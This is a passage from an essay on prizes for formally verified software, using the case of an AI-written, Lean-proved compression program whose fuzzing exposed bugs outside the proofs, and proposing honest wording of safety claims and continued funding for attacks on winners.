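The other serious objection is that a prize for a "provably safe" system may make people trust the system too much. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That theorem alone does not show that the program makes files smaller. Claude ran fuzzers on the program for about 19 hours without knowing that it had been verified. The fuzzers found a 156-byte file that crashed the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified. They also exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

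But in more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, an excellent record for software of this kind. Both bugs were outside what the proofs covered. The case supports proof as a method and shows why the word "verified" misleads without a statement of its limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats a formal proof as one kind of evidence among several, and judges it partly by how closely the verified model matches the real system. Engineers can use evidence that way, but journalists and customers may only hear that a system won a safety prize.

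Organisers can reduce that risk by making the prize money conditional on the wording of any public claim. For a library in Anthropic's study, an honest claim would be that no input under 64 MB crashes a specified entry point on a modelled RISC-V computer. That wording is awkward for a press release, but a buyer can see from it what to check next. Organisers should also keep paying for attacks on the winning systems, including the parts no proof covers.

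A sponsor might also ask whether a contest is necessary, since Anthropic verified parts of 123 libraries without one. In the Rust contest, the sponsor's engineers covered far more functions with one tool than outside entrants had covered by hand. But the entrants' work also persuaded Rust's developers to accept contracts as an experimental feature of the language. Prize money for code proofs would now probably add little to what companies are already doing. The case for a contest is stronger for specifications and refutations, because companies have less reason to publish evidence that their own guarantees are too weak.

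Finally, verified software is useful only if people adopt it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a barrier alongside missing tools and cost, and warns that AI may not remove organisational inertia. A sponsor could hold back part of each prize until someone outside the contest has run the winning system for a year. This would delay payment to small teams that need the money, so the withheld share should be modest.
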